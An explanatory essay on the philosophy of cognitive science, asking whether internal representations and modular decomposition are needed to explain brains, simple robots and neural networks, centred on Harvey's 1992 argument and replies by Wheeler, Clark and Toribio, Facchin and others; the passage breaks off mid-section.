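# Do we need representations to explain minds and neural networks? How to test when dividing a system into modules is useful

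## Representations, modules and the computer picture of the mind

An internal representation is a state inside a person, an animal or a machine that stands for something else, usually something in the world. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists routinely use such states to explain behaviour. For example, they say that a rat finds its way through a maze because cells in its brain represent places. A minority of roboticists and philosophers think that such explanations are often optional and sometimes misleading. The two sides disagree, for instance, about whether a very simple robot that turns towards a light and drives up to it must contain something that stands for the light.

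The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described machines like this in *Vehicles*, a book of thought experiments from 1984. One has a light sensor and a motor on each side, and each sensor drives the motor on the opposite side. A lamp on the left excites the left sensor more, so the right wheel spins faster and the robot turns left, towards the lamp. Swarthmore College's *Braitenberg Vehicle2b*, a short robot-control program, steers the robot in three lines. The first sets the left motor's speed from the brightest reading on the right, the second sets the right motor's speed from the brightest reading on the left, and the third sends both speeds to the wheels. The few other instructions free the robot when it gets stuck.

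People who watch such a robot tend to attribute a character to it. Braitenberg expected us to call the light-seeker aggressive, because it keeps going until it hits the lamp, and to call a similar vehicle that steers away from light a coward. Smart (2020), in *Planet Braitenberg*, built virtual versions in a video-game engine, which show that a small change can alter a vehicle's apparent character. Each vehicle averages the brightness in its two camera eyes and steers towards the brighter side, and a curve relating brightness to motor power determines how active it is. If the curve rises from 0 in darkness to 300 in full light, the vehicle is most active in front of the lamp. If the curve is reversed, the vehicle stays still there. The body, sensors and surroundings are the same in both cases. A spectator can describe the behaviour quite well by saying that one vehicle lusts after the light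 and the other loves it, without knowing anything about the curve.

### What people mean by a representation

Whether the robot represents the light depends on how much one asks of a representation. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, start from a broad definition: a state inside an agent that has meaning, or that stands in for a part of the environment, for another internal state, or even for something that does not exist, such as a unicorn. They then sort the ways researchers use the word into three levels:

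- **Information.** A state represents whatever it carries information about, which means whatever it statistically depends on. By this standard your heart rate represents how excited you are.
- **Usability.** The information must also bear on the system's goals, or come in a form that a later stage could read, or both. Signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but so tangled up with everything else that a simple decoder cannot get it out.
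- **Use.** The state must make a difference to what the system goes on to do.

On a generous reading, the light-seeking robot passes the test for representation at every level. Its sensor readings depend on the light, matter for the task and set the speed of the wheels. If that is enough for representation, the answer to the opening question is trivially yes.

Many people use "representation" in a stricter sense. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reserves the word for internal proxies, which an organism forms from information about features of its surroundings and works on over time to figure out what to do. The paper contrasts this with feedback loops, in which the organism keeps some quantity under control by acting, sensing the result and acting again. The robot seems to use a feedback loop. It turns, which shrinks the gap between its two readings, and then it stops turning.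 It never works on a stand-in for the lamp, because it can always steer by the lamp itself.

Teaching slides on Dynamic Field Theory, a way of modelling nervous systems with equations, add two complications to the robot's task. In one, the robot faces two lamps and has to settle on one before it moves, so the position of its wheels cannot record the choice. In the other, the lamp is switched off and the robot has to act on it anyway, though its sensors can no longer detect it. Some internal state then has to carry the lamp's direction until the robot acts, and "stand-in" begins to look like a fair description of that state. Baker and colleagues make a similar distinction. Behaviour that depends only on current sensory input is at least a candidate for explanation without representations. Abilities such as planning and imagining, which philosophers call "representation-hungry", are much harder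 to explain that way.

Scientists are less sure what counts as a representation than their constant use of the word suggests. The commentary *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023) discusses four experiments in which Favela and Machery gave researchers short descriptions of brain activity. Neuroscientists and psychologists were generally not confident about whether to call the activity a representation.

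### Perception, planning, action

The classic design for an intelligent machine is built around internal proxies. Harvey (1992) attacks this design in *Untimed and Misrepresented*, a paper from the University of Sussex, and describes it as a chain of three modules. A perception module turns sensory signals into a world model, an internal description of what is where. A planning module reasons over the world model to reach a decision, and an action module translates the decision into movements. A light-seeking robot built this way would take a picture, work out that there is a lamp two metres away and thirty degrees to the left, mark the lamp on a map, compute a path across the map, and convert the path into wheel speeds.

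That sounds too elaborate for chasing a lamp, but it remains the default for harder tasks. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) describe a widely used framework for explaining the brain in nearly the same terms. In this framework, the brain transforms sensory input into representations of features, combines them through computations in reasoning, planning and memory, and converts the resulting course of action into motor commands.

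Harvey traces the design to the "computer metaphor". A computer manipulates symbols, but the light that falls on the retina is not symbolic, so it seems that something must translate it into symbols. Harvey suspects that people have in mind a program like a word processor, which waits for a keystroke, responds almost at once, and waits again. The metaphor also encourages people to assume that signals between modules travel one way, from the senses towards the muscles, and that any loops stay inside a module. But Harvey points out that in primates, many more nerve fibres run back from the visual cortex to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station between eye and cortex, than run forward to it from the retina.

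Describing the classic design requires dividing the system into parts. A decomposition is a division of a system into parts for the purpose of explaining it. A module is a part that does its own job and affects the other parts only through limited signals. The classic design is a decomposition into three modules, and its world model counts as a representation because one module, perception, produces it and another, planning, uses it. Without a boundary between perception and planning, it is hard to say where the world model is or what it is a model *for*. Harvey based his argument on this dependence, demanding that anyone who claims a representation name the parties involved, in the form "P is used by Q to represent R to S".

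The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave "module" a stricter sense in his book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists his nine marks of a module, including speed, automatic operation and a characteristic way of breaking down. The most important is informational encapsulation, which means that the module cannot use what the rest of the mind knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal even after you have measured them. Fodor thought that the systems for perception and language are modular in this sense, and that the central systems for belief and planning are not. So the planning box in the classic design can fail Fodor's test and still be a module in the loose sense, which is the sense Harvey's argument needs.

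### Neural networks

In the classic design a programmer draws the boundaries between modules. A neural network usually comes with no such drawing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes it as a large number of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, joined by connections. Each unit has an activation, which is just a number. Each connection has a weight, positive or negative, that fixes how strongly one unit pushes another up or down. To find its own activation, a unit multiplies the activation of every unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*, which typically squeezes it into a range such as 0 to 1:

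activation = *f*(*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ)

Input units take their values from outside, output units deliver the result, and those in between are hidden units, often arranged in layers. Braitenberg's light-seeker, about the smallest useful example, has two input units (the sensors), two output units (the motors), a positive weight on each crossed connection, and no hidden units.

In larger networks, a training procedure usually sets the weights, rather than a person. It compares the network's output with the desired output, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. The trainer decides what the inputs and outputs mean, but nobody specifies what the hidden units should do. What they represent, if anything, is therefore a more open question than what a labelled variable in a program represents.

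In a feedforward network, activation travels only from input towards output, and the same input always gives the same output. A recurrent network also has connections that lead back, so its response depends on its recent activity as well as the current input. Even very simple animals need something like this, because they learn to ignore a stimulus that keeps repeating. Feedforward layers fit the picture of modules that each pass results to the next, but recurrent connections make it harder to say which part is sending and which is receiving.

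### Dynamical systems and attractors

Those who doubt the computer picture often put a different one in its place, which they take from physics. A dynamical system is anything whose present state, together with a rule for change, fixes its future states. A cup of coffee on a table will do. Its state is a single number, the temperature *T*, and its rule is roughly

d*T*/d*t* = −*k*(*T* − *T*room)

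where *k* is a positive constant that depends on the cup. The further the coffee is from room temperature, the faster it moves towards it. Hot coffee cools, iced coffee warms, and both end up in the same place. Room temperature is an attractor, a state towards which the system settles from nearby states. (An attractor can also be a repeating cycle, like the steady swing of a clock's pendulum.) The equation accounts for everything the temperature does, and no one is tempted to say that the coffee represents the room.

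A recurrent network is a dynamical system too, as Schöner (2022), in *Dynamical Systems Approaches to Cognition*, points out, since its previous outputs help to determine its current inputs. Schöner's own models track an activation *u* at each point along some dimension, for instance the direction of a lamp. As long as the points do not influence one another, the rule is the coffee rule with new letters,

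τ d*u*/d*t* = −*u* + *h* + *s*

where *h* is a resting level, *s* is the input from the senses, and τ, about ten milliseconds, sets the pace. Activation simply settles at *h* + *s*. Schöner then lets active points excite their near neighbours and inhibit points further off, and a second kind of attractor appears: a local peak of activation that props itself up. Over a certain range of input strengths both the low state and the peak are stable, and the starting state decides which one the network ends in. If the interaction is strong enough, the peak survives with no input whatever. A robot with such a network could keep the direction of a lamp after the lamp had gone out.

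Schöner calls these peaks "units of representation". Each peak is an attractor and, on Schöner's account, also stands for something. A stricter dynamical explanation gives only the equations and does not claim that any state stands for anything. Both explanations use the same mathematics, so the mathematics does not determine which one to choose.

### Brooks's robots

The best-known attempt to build machines without the classic design came from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who defended it in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). Brooks divided the robot by activity. The bottom layer of one early robot only prevented collisions, using distance readings from a ring of sonars to move the robot away from whatever was close. A second layer, added once the first one worked, made the robot wander by choosing a new random heading every ten seconds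 or so. A third made it look for distant places and try to reach them, overriding the wandering when necessary. Each layer connected sensors to motors by itself, and the lower layers kept working underneath the higher ones. The robot had neither a central world model nor a planner that consulted one. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, so the robot should keep looking at it.

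Numbers passed along the wires inside these robots, and Brooks anticipated the objection that they were implicit representations. He rejected the term because he thought they differed too much from what artificial intelligence researchers normally mean by "representation". He also still used modules. Harvey describes the change as one from functional to behavioural decomposition, and each layer still has its own job and exchanges only limited signals with the others.

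In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, published in the same volume of *Artificial Intelligence*, Kirsh (1991) agreed with much of Brooks's argument. Kirsh accepted that a "startling amount" of intelligent activity needs no reasoning or thought if the creature's perception is tuned to the properties that matter for its task. But Kirsh saw a limit to how far a creature could go without concepts. Trouble might start with tasks like that of the robot that must act on a vanished lamp, although remembering one direction falls far short of having a concept.

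### Three questions in one

"Are there representations in there?" can mean at least three things, and people on both sides slide between them.

One question is whether representations exist. In *Anti-Representationalism and the Dynamical Stance*, Chemero (2000) divided the case against representations into two claims, that cognitive systems don't contain them and that these systems are best explained without them. He concluded that the first is probably false, given the definitions that both sides accept, but that the second might turn out to be true. Someone can therefore grant that a robot contains representations and still explain it without them. Baker and colleagues think the existence question matters much less once one sees how many different things "representation" means in working science. They replace it with the more answerable question of whether a brain really has the structure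 that a particular theory attributes to it.

Strictly speaking, explanations perhaps almost never need to mention representations. A patient engineer could explain every move of a chess program by tracing voltages through the chip, without mentioning a representation of a queen.

Nobody would want that explanation, though, so we also need to ask whether mentioning representations *helps*. For the chess program, it does. If you know that a certain block of memory stands for the queen's position, you can predict how altering that block will affect the program, find the fault when it makes an illegal move, and apply what you learned to another program on different hardware. For the robot with two crossed wires, saying that the left sensor's reading represents the brightness on the left is true in the loosest sense, but it adds nothing to the wiring diagram. Brains and large networks could fall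 anywhere between the two. Harvey flatly denied that representations are necessary, but he gave no general verdict on whether representation-talk, the practice of explaining a system by saying what its inner states stand for, might still be useful in some circumstances. He called that "an experimental matter".

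## Harvey's argument that representations are optional

Harvey reached this position by thinking about ordinary symbols, the kind that people use with one another. The argument takes up about three pages of the 1992 paper. He does not number its steps, but they come out roughly like this:

1. Representing takes a user and a receiver. Somebody, Q, uses a symbol, P, to represent some thing, R, to somebody else, S.
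2. There are no people inside a neural network, so only modules can play the parts of Q and S.
3. An observer decides where one module ends and the next begins.
4. An observer can divide any network into modules, usually in many ways, and often has little reason to prefer one way to another.
5. So an observer can always describe a network as containing representations. Whether the description helps is a separate matter.
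6. Nothing guarantees in advance that every part of a brain divides into modules well enough for the description to help.

### Who is Q and who is S?

A European or American who crooks a raised forefinger at you probably means "come here". In Turkey, Harvey notes, people hold a hand out flat, palm down, and flap it to say the same thing. Neither gesture means anything apart from the people who use it and see it. English speakers can usually forget this because they nearly always talk to other English speakers, and mathematicians can because they learn shared conventions in their training. Harvey thinks researchers have carried this habit of forgetting over to brains and networks, where nobody has agreed on any conventions. So besides the names of Q and S, he wants at least a suggestion of how the convention between them arose.

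A computer program is an easier case than a brain. If a programmer stores the size of a population in a variable named `pop_size`, the programmer is Q, and S is anyone who reads the program, including the programmer. Another variable, `i`, might count how many times the program has gone round a loop, but no person needs to look at it while the program runs. Harvey says that programmers use a metaphor in which little people, or homunculi, work inside the program. One keeps the count and others consult it, so `i` represents the number of loops to them. The metaphor is harmless because anyone can check the program's text to see which lines change `i` and which depend on it.

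The input and output units of a neural network are like `pop_size`. The hidden units are more like `i`, but without a text to check. Harvey mocks researchers who study the insides of a trained network to learn what a pattern of activity represents, comparing them to people who read the future in the innards of a sacrificed chicken. He thinks their question has no answer until somebody divides the network into modules and says which module sends the pattern and which one receives it.

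Most people who talk about representations in networks have a division into layers in mind, whether or not they mention it. One layer is Q, the next is S, and P is the pattern of activation that passes between them. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues wrote a well-known 1986 chapter on distributed representations, which are spread over many units. Harvey finds that the chapter makes good sense if the layers are taken as Q and S, although it does not say this explicitly.

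A natural rule for dividing a network into modules would be to look for groups of units with many connections inside each group and few between groups. Layers fit this rule badly, because in a standard feedforward network every connection runs from one layer to another. Harvey takes this as a sign that the usual division into layers is based more on convention than on the network's structure.

Harvey's claim that no division is much better than another looks weak for a simple feedforward network. If no connection skips a layer, everything that affects the later layers has to pass through the activations of the layer before them. That is a good reason to draw a boundary there, and counting connections does not reveal it.

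Harvey's argument looks stronger for a network with loops, like the one that joins the visual cortex to the relay station between it and the eye. If the cortex sends more fibres to the relay station than the eye does, it is no longer obvious which is the sender and which is the receiver. Harvey thinks that people who train artificial networks also play down the backward traffic. In the usual training method, error signals travel backwards through the layers, but people treat this as separate from the network's real work, which runs forwards. A system is also much harder to describe as a series of stages if signals take different times to arrive and no central clock keeps the parts in step.

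### Marr's two types of theory

A system with loops might still have a best division that nobody has found yet. Harvey argued that some systems may have none, using a distinction from David Marr, who helped found the computational study of vision.

Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, says that a problem has a Type 1 theory when we can state what a system has to compute, and why, separately from how the system computes it. Marr's model example is the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. Mathematicians understand the transform very well, and the theory is the same whether a computer calculates it step by step with a fast algorithm or an optical device calculates it all at once.

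A problem has a Type 2 theory when it does not separate in this way. Many processes act at once, and their "interaction is its own simplest description". Marr suggested protein folding as an example. A long chain of amino acids flaps about in a fluid while a large number of forces act on it. Only a few of these forces are decisive at any moment, and they differ from stage to stage, so a theory simplified by omitting some of them will miss something crucial. In 1977, the most promising approach was to simulate everything in detail until the chain settled.

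Harvey infers that we can divide a Type 2 system only arbitrarily, so talking about representations is less likely to help us understand it. He draws a comparison with the four-colour theorem, which is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map without giving two neighbouring regions the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by having computers work through many special cases for thousands of hours, and no one can take in the whole proof. Harvey sees no reason to assume in advance that the workings of every part of the brain are simpler than that proof.

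Harvey's comparison with the four-colour proof does not quite support his argument. The proof is too big to grasp, but it divides well into cases, and one can check each case without looking at the others. A brain could likewise be enormously complicated and still be modular.

Protein folding is closer to the example Harvey needs, but Marr drew a different lesson from it. He suspected that no single theory explains how we separate a figure from its background, because the job probably takes many kinds of knowledge and many techniques. But he expected researchers to work these out one by one, with performance improving as they added each one. The result would be a Type 2 theory with parts that can be studied separately. The processes that separate figure from background also work on what Marr called the primal sketch, an internal description of the brightness changes in an image, so a Type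 2 theory can still use representations.

Marr thought that the visual system must contain separate modules for things like motion, depth and colour, because animals evolve new abilities and it is easier to add one to a system that is already roughly modular. He also called Type 1 and Type 2 theories the ends of a spectrum, and warned that failing to find a Type 1 theory does not show that there isn't one.

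However, evolution need not work the way Marr expected. Pöyhönen and a colleague at the University of Helsinki used a simple genetic algorithm, a program that breeds designs by repeatedly copying and varying the more successful ones. It produced designs that did not break down into subtasks. Harvey says in a footnote that human engineers may have to stick to problems they can divide up, but artificial evolution does not, which is one reason he and colleagues at Sussex were evolving robots. The Helsinki result shows that evolved systems need not be modular, which is all Harvey's argument requires, but it doesn't show how often natural selection produces non-modular ones.

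### How much Harvey's conclusion covers

Harvey concludes that there is no a priori reason, meaning no reason in advance of looking, why *all* parts of the brain should be modular enough for talk of representations to be relevant. Most of the brain, or even all of it, could still turn out to be modular, and a good explanation of a brain could still mention representations. At the end of the paper, Harvey says explicitly that he is not ruling out a useful interpretation of some part of the human brain as a parallel computer.

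But Harvey also answers the question "Are representations needed?" with a plain no, which is more than his premises support. If we cannot know in advance whether a brain divides well into modules, we cannot know whether we will need representations to explain it. "Not necessarily" would have been a safer answer, and may be all he meant.

The argument also seems to contain a tension. Harvey says that we can find representations in any network if we want to, but also that some systems may be unsuited to representation-talk. Both can be true, because a possible division need not be a good one. We could draw an imaginary line through a pot of boiling soup, call the two halves modules, and describe the currents that cross the line as messages, but this wouldn't help us understand the soup. The argument therefore depends heavily on the difference between possible divisions and good ones, and Harvey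 says very little about how to tell whether a division is good.

### Does an observer have to choose the modules?

Harvey's examples suggest that an observer does not always have a free choice. He says that a program "wears its origins on its sleeve", and he accepts that a network designed as a set of modules contains representations in the same sense as a program does. In those cases the system's history determines what the parts are, whatever a later observer says. If a designer can determine which parts are Q and S, perhaps natural selection can too.

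The philosopher Ruth Millikan has developed an account of signs along these lines since the 1980s. *Teleosemantics* (Papineau 2016) illustrates it with monkeys that call to one another. The monkey that calls is the producer of the sign, and the monkey that responds is the consumer. The consumer's behaviour determines what the call means. Suppose monkeys run up the nearest tree when they hear a certain call. This helps them survive if a leopard is nearby and wastes effort otherwise. The call means that a leopard is nearby, because that is when the response is appropriate.

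The producer and the consumer in this account need not be separate animals. One part of a brain could have evolved to produce a signal, and another to respond to it. If so, Q and S are a matter of biological fact, and so is the origin of the convention that Harvey asks about. It arose because animals in which the two parts worked together left more descendants. This account has the same structure as Harvey's formula, including Q and S, but gives selection the role that he gives to the observer.

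This is a serious objection to the claim that representations exist only relative to an observer's choices, but it does less damage to Harvey's conclusion. Selection can turn two parts into a producer and a consumer only if there are two distinct parts, each with an effect steady enough to make a difference to survival. In a thoroughly tangled network, selection may have favoured the network as a whole without giving any part its own function. We would therefore still have to study brains to find out whether they have distinct parts with steady effects.

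The evolutionary account also has a drawback for anyone who mainly wants to know whether talking about representations is useful. It makes what a state represents depend on its history. Two physically identical networks could represent different things because they came about in different ways, yet they would respond identically to every test. Knowing about this difference would not help anyone predict what either network will do, or repair it.

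Even without an appeal to evolution, the fact that an observer chooses the division does not imply that all choices are equally good. A butcher chooses where to cut, but it is easier to cut through a joint than through bone. Harvey can allow for this, since he thinks experiments can show how useful a division is. His point about the observer is best read as a demand that people state which division they are using.

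### Can there be representation without modules?

Several popular definitions of representation mention neither a sender nor a receiver. Facchin, who opposes representations, says in a recent paper, *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, that those who believe in them usually think of them as either trackers or structural analogues. A tracker's state varies with the state of something else, as a fuel gauge's does with the level in the tank. A structural analogue, such as a map, has parts that are related to one another in the same way as the parts of the thing it represents. Facchin also quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's definition, on which a system represents something when it adjusts its behaviour to a thing that is not reliably present, using a stand-in that belongs to a general scheme of such stand-ins.

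A network could meet any of these definitions without dividing neatly into modules. For example, activity spread across the whole network might still track the direction of a lamp. People who accept such definitions can reject an early step in Harvey's argument, the claim that a representation has to be *to* someone.

Harvey asks such people to explain how the same symbol can represent different things to different communities. The problem arises for networks as well as gestures, because a pattern of activity in a network usually tracks many things at once. Activity that correlates with the direction of the lamp may also correlate with the position of the robot's shadow and the angle of its wheels. We need some further fact to say that the activity represents the lamp and not the shadow. An obvious candidate is what the rest of the system does with the activity, but using that fact means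 we are talking about a receiver again.

Still, a system can have a receiver without dividing fully into modules. If a pattern of activity somewhere in a network reliably steers the wheels towards the lamp, then the wheels and their motors are a sort of receiver, however tangled the network behind them. That gives us one representation at the network's output, but it doesn't explain how the network produced it, which is what most scientists hope to learn by talking about *internal* representations. For that, they need to find senders and receivers further inside the network.

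### Wheeler's two threats

The philosopher Michael Wheeler agrees with Harvey that representing takes modules, and he gives a more definite account of how a brain might lack them. Wheeler (2008), in *Minimal Representing*, calls a system "homuncular" if it consists of communicating modules, organised in a hierarchy, that each carry out a well-defined part of the overall task. These modules correspond to Harvey's little people. In Wheeler's view, only a homuncular system can contain representations. He has discussed two threats to the idea that fast, fluent action depends on representations.

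One threat is what Wheeler calls "nontrivial causal spread". An animal's body or surroundings may produce flexible behaviour that we were inclined to credit to its brain. Facchin gives the example of a robot cricket built by the biologist Barbara Webb. Female crickets find males by their song, which they have to pick out from all the other sounds around them. According to Facchin, both the cricket and the robot do this without comparing each sound with a stored copy of the song, because the shape of the body lets only the right song through for further processing.

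Wheeler (2005) thinks that representations can survive this threat even if the nervous system is responsible for only *some* of the flexibility, provided that it is homuncular and its inner signals are arbitrary. "Arbitrary" means roughly that a different physical signal could have done the same job if the rest of the system had treated it the same way, just as a flapping hand can do the job of a crooked finger. So the cricket's neurons might still represent something even though its body also contributes to its flexible behavior.

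The other threat is more serious. Wheeler calls it *continuous reciprocal causation*, a term he takes from the philosopher Andy Clark. The effect of each part depends on what many other parts are doing, their effects depend on it in turn, and all these contributions can change radically over time. In a homuncular system, one part of a robot's network might keep track of the robot's heading, and it would still be doing that job tomorrow. With enough continuous reciprocal causation, a group of units might help to track the heading while the robot turns left, then help to control its speed a moment later, when the heading depends on half the network. No part would keep a job for long enough to count as Q or S.

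Wheeler argues that representation requires a homuncular system, which requires modules, which in turn require parts that we can identify again and that have distinct, stable roles. Such parts become harder to find as continuous reciprocal causation increases.

Wheeler's version improves on Harvey's. Wheeler asks what a network's parts do over time, whereas Harvey's question of how many ways there are to divide the network sounds like one about the observer rather than the network. Because continuous reciprocal causation comes in degrees, Wheeler can also say that talk of representations gradually becomes less helpful, while Harvey mostly contrasts systems that divide well with systems that don't.

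The part of the definition about changing jobs matters more than the part about mutual influence. Two people in conversation constantly influence each other, and each still tells the other things. The fibres that run back from the visual cortex to the relay station show that the two influence each other, but not that either keeps changing its job.

Anyone who explains the brain in terms of representations is therefore making what Wheeler calls an "empirical bet" that nervous systems do not work like this, or not very much. Wheeler has never sounded sure of winning it. In *Friends Reunited*, the summary of a talk, Wheeler (2002) says the question is "nowhere near as clear cut as we might naively imagine". Three years later he called continuous reciprocal causation a "stern test" for our intuitions about representation.

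By 2008 Wheeler thought that some real-time action may well depend on continuous reciprocal causation, and that representations have no place in such action. But he saw no good reason to think that all real-time action depends on it, and he doubted that reciprocal causation alone could explain how an animal responds to what is relevant in its situation. He suggested that a creature has several special-purpose systems, some of which are homuncular and contain representations, and that continuous reciprocal causation governs the switches between them. This is a conjecture about how brains might be organised, and supporting it would take a lot of neuroscience.

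One of Wheeler's examples shows how simple a representation can be. Toto, a mobile robot built by Maja Matarić, has sonar and a compass. When it keeps detecting something close on its right while its compass bearing stays the same, it records a "right-wall". It stores such landmarks as connected points in a graph, and later uses the graph to find paths. This fits Harvey's formula easily, because the part that detects landmarks uses a point in the graph to represent a wall to the part that finds paths. Toto records the wall in terms of what its own sensors register as it drives past, without a picture of the wall or a general model of the world.

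### Representation-hungry tasks

Toto can also plan a path to a wall that its sonar cannot currently detect. In a 1994 paper, Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued that opponents of representations had avoided tasks like this. The two accepted that robots like Brooks's worked without representations. But the surroundings gave those robots a suitable signal at every moment of their tasks, and Clark and Toribio thought that one could not generalise from such cases to all intelligence. Their paper introduced the term "representation-hungry" for tasks like Toto's and described two kinds.

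In one variety, the thing that matters is absent because it is out of range, in the past or future, or imaginary. In Clark and Toribio's example, a macaque that grooms a high-ranking female tends to get her support in fights, so it is wise for other macaques not to pick a fight with a monkey they have seen grooming her. Macaques often avoid such fights, even long after the grooming is over. It is natural to think that they have stored something about who groomed whom.

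The other variety involves something abstract, meaning that its instances have little in common physically. Facchin's example is the pope's belongings. A ring, a robe and a staff look nothing alike, and none gives off a signal that marks it as the pope's. Clark and Toribio thought that a creature that treats such things alike must first bring them under a common inner state, then base its further processing on that state.

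If they are right, we could infer representations from what a creature can do, without first settling whether its brain is modular. Degenaar and Myin (2014), in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, reply that a creature's ability to deal with absent or abstract things is not enough to support the inference. They leave open whether there are other reasons to believe in representations.

The simplest example is a woman who has to walk around a sideboard every time she goes through her hallway. One day someone removes the sideboard, and she still walks in the same curve, perhaps because the lights are off and she hasn't noticed. She is doing exactly what she did before, and probably in the same way. If her earlier walks did not involve a representation of the sideboard, it would be odd if removing the sideboard had created one.

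Degenaar and Myin turn to visual imagination because, unlike avoiding a sideboard, it normally concerns something absent. Many researchers think that imagining a thing is a lot like seeing it. It involves many of the same brain areas, and people who imagine an object tend to make some of the eye movements they would make when looking at it. If seeing involves representations, then imagining presumably does too. But some philosophers and psychologists hold that seeing is a skilled way of exploring one's surroundings and involves no inner picture. They can say that imagining is a partial rerun of that exploration. One's view of imagination will therefore depend on one's view of perception, and the object's absence does not settle which view is right.

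As for abstractness, Degenaar and Myin point out that different causes often have the same effect. You can move a small piece of iron by pushing it, blowing on it or holding a magnet near it. Nobody thinks the iron's movement represents the push, the breath and the magnet. So when many different stimuli lead to one inner state, we need a further reason to call that state a representation.

These replies work against the claim that absence or abstractness by itself requires representations. But the macaques are harder to dismiss than the sideboard. The woman's habit, built up over years, always produces the same movement, whereas the monkey has seen particular individuals together and adjusts its behaviour to them in new situations. Degenaar and Myin could say that watching the grooming changed the monkey's dispositions, much as years of walking changed the woman's, which is surely true but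 leaves out the monkey's flexibility. If the monkey also used what it saw to decide whom to groom and whom to follow, we might be tempted to say that several processes use one record. This flexible use would be our reason for saying that there is something like a Q and an S.

Facchin also thinks that Degenaar and Myin misread their opponents. Clark and Toribio said that nobody had yet explained representation-hungry tasks without representations, and challenged others to do so. They did not say that such explanations were inconceivable. Facchin tries to remove the challenge by attacking an assumption behind it, namely that when a thing is absent, the surroundings generally do not supply the information needed to deal with it.

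Facchin's counterexample is Benedetta, who lands at Malpensa airport on her first visit to Milan and wants to see the cathedral, about 60 kilometres away. She has no mental map of the city. She takes the train to the central station, changes to the yellow metro line, counts three stops, climbs the stairs and finds the cathedral in front of her. Along the way, she can get all the information she needs from signs, maps, her phone and the locals.

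That is a fair description of how people get around in strange cities, but it is of limited help to those who want to do without representations. A metro map is a representation in Harvey's most literal sense, because a transport company uses it to represent its lines to passengers, and macaques have no such maps. Something in Benedetta also has to keep her heading for the cathedral rather than the first café she passes. Facchin accepts that the example does not rule out representations in her head, and claims only to have shown that the challenge rests on a false assumption.

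Harvey's formula distinguishes having a lasting inner state from having one part that represents something to another, which the phrase "representation-hungry" conflates. The robot that has to act on a vanished lamp needs a lasting inner state, but any recurrent network can have one, with or without modules. If one group of units holds the lamp's direction and another group uses it to steer, we can say that the first group represents the lamp to the second. But the same units might hold the direction and drive the wheels, with every unit involved in both tasks. Either robot would remember the lamp and reach it, so we have to examine the network itself to find out which kind a robot has.

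## Deciding what "useful" means before testing

Harvey called the usefulness of representation-talk an experimental matter, but an experiment can settle it only if people agree on how to interpret the result. Haselager, de Groot and van Rappard (2003), in *Representationalism versus anti-representationalism*, argued that cognitive scientists lack such agreement. They took up Cliff and Noble's 1997 question of how we would recognise internal representations if evolution had produced them, and answered that we have no test for doing so. Their example was the governor, a device that steadies the speed of a steam engine. Philosophers understand how it works but disagree about whether it contains representations, and another measurement of it seems unlikely to change anyone's mind. Haselager and colleagues concluded that the two camps were having "a debate for the sake of appearance".

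### A test that everything passes

*Representación y causalidad en las discusiones actuales sobre cognición* (Castellano, 2014) describes a test for representations that Haselager and colleagues criticised. The test looks for matching structure, or isomorphism. A researcher takes a model of a system that works with representations and lists the model's states in the order they occur. The researcher then tries to pair each state with physical states of the thing being studied, so that the physical states follow one another in the same order. If such a pairing exists, then by this test the thing contains representations.

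The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that such pairings are too easy to find. Suppose the model goes through the states ABABABA, and you measure the temperature of a cooling cup of coffee once a minute until you have seven readings. If you count the first, third, fifth and seventh temperatures as state A and the other three as state B, the coffee has also gone through ABABABA. Putnam thought the same method would work for any ordinary object and any model with a finite number of states, in which case everything contains whatever representations you like.

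David Chalmers replied that Putnam's pairing covers only what the object happened to do. A genuine match must also cover what the object would do, so that whenever it is in a physical state that counts as A, however it got there, it goes on to one that counts as B. Castellano accepts this reply but thinks the test is still too weak. Chalmers admitted that any object containing a clock and a dial would still match some very simple models.

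Even a perfectly reliable match may not be worth calling a representation. Haselager and colleagues pointed out that we could say a bicycle's chain represents the force on the pedals, and that the sprocket uses the chain to determine the speed of the wheel. This description fits Harvey's formula, with the pedals as Q and the sprocket as S.

### Stating a definition first

Haselager and colleagues asked for "a more stringent definition" of representation, in a passage that Tonneau (2011) quotes in *Metaphor and Truth*. Mark Rowlands, however, argued in 2017 that any choice of which properties make something a mental representation is arbitrary, so nothing of practical or theoretical importance depends on whether minds contain any.

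Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who would like to do without representations, answered Rowlands in *Much ado about nothing?* (2018). They concede that it is pointless to ask whether minds contain representations without defining the term. But once people stipulate a definition, they can have a real disagreement. Hutto and Myin choose the traditional notion, on which a mental state presents its object in a particular way. For example, someone can think of Venus as the morning star without thinking of it as the evening star. They then describe a rival theory without such states and argue that it explains just as much while assuming less.

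Castellano proposes a different requirement, that a system represents only if it is disposed to correct its own mistakes. Suppose an antelope runs from a zebra as if from a lion. We could say that the antelope mistook the zebra for a lion, or that it correctly detected a "lion or zebra". We can observe whether it stops running once it gets a better look, and if it does, we have a reason to prefer the first description. The governor never adjusts its responses in this way, so Castellano concludes that it does not represent anything.

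Stipulating a definition of "representation" makes the question testable, but we still have to choose the definition. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether representations exist. It matters less for Harvey's question, because we can test whether each definition leads to helpful explanations. A definition broad enough to include bicycles probably won't help much.

### Three levels of use

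Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels (information, usability and use) that are a good source of definitions to test. Suppose a monkey watches a field of moving dots and has to judge their overall direction. At the level of information, any activity in its nervous system that depends on the direction of the dots represents that direction, however hard it would be to work out the direction from that activity.

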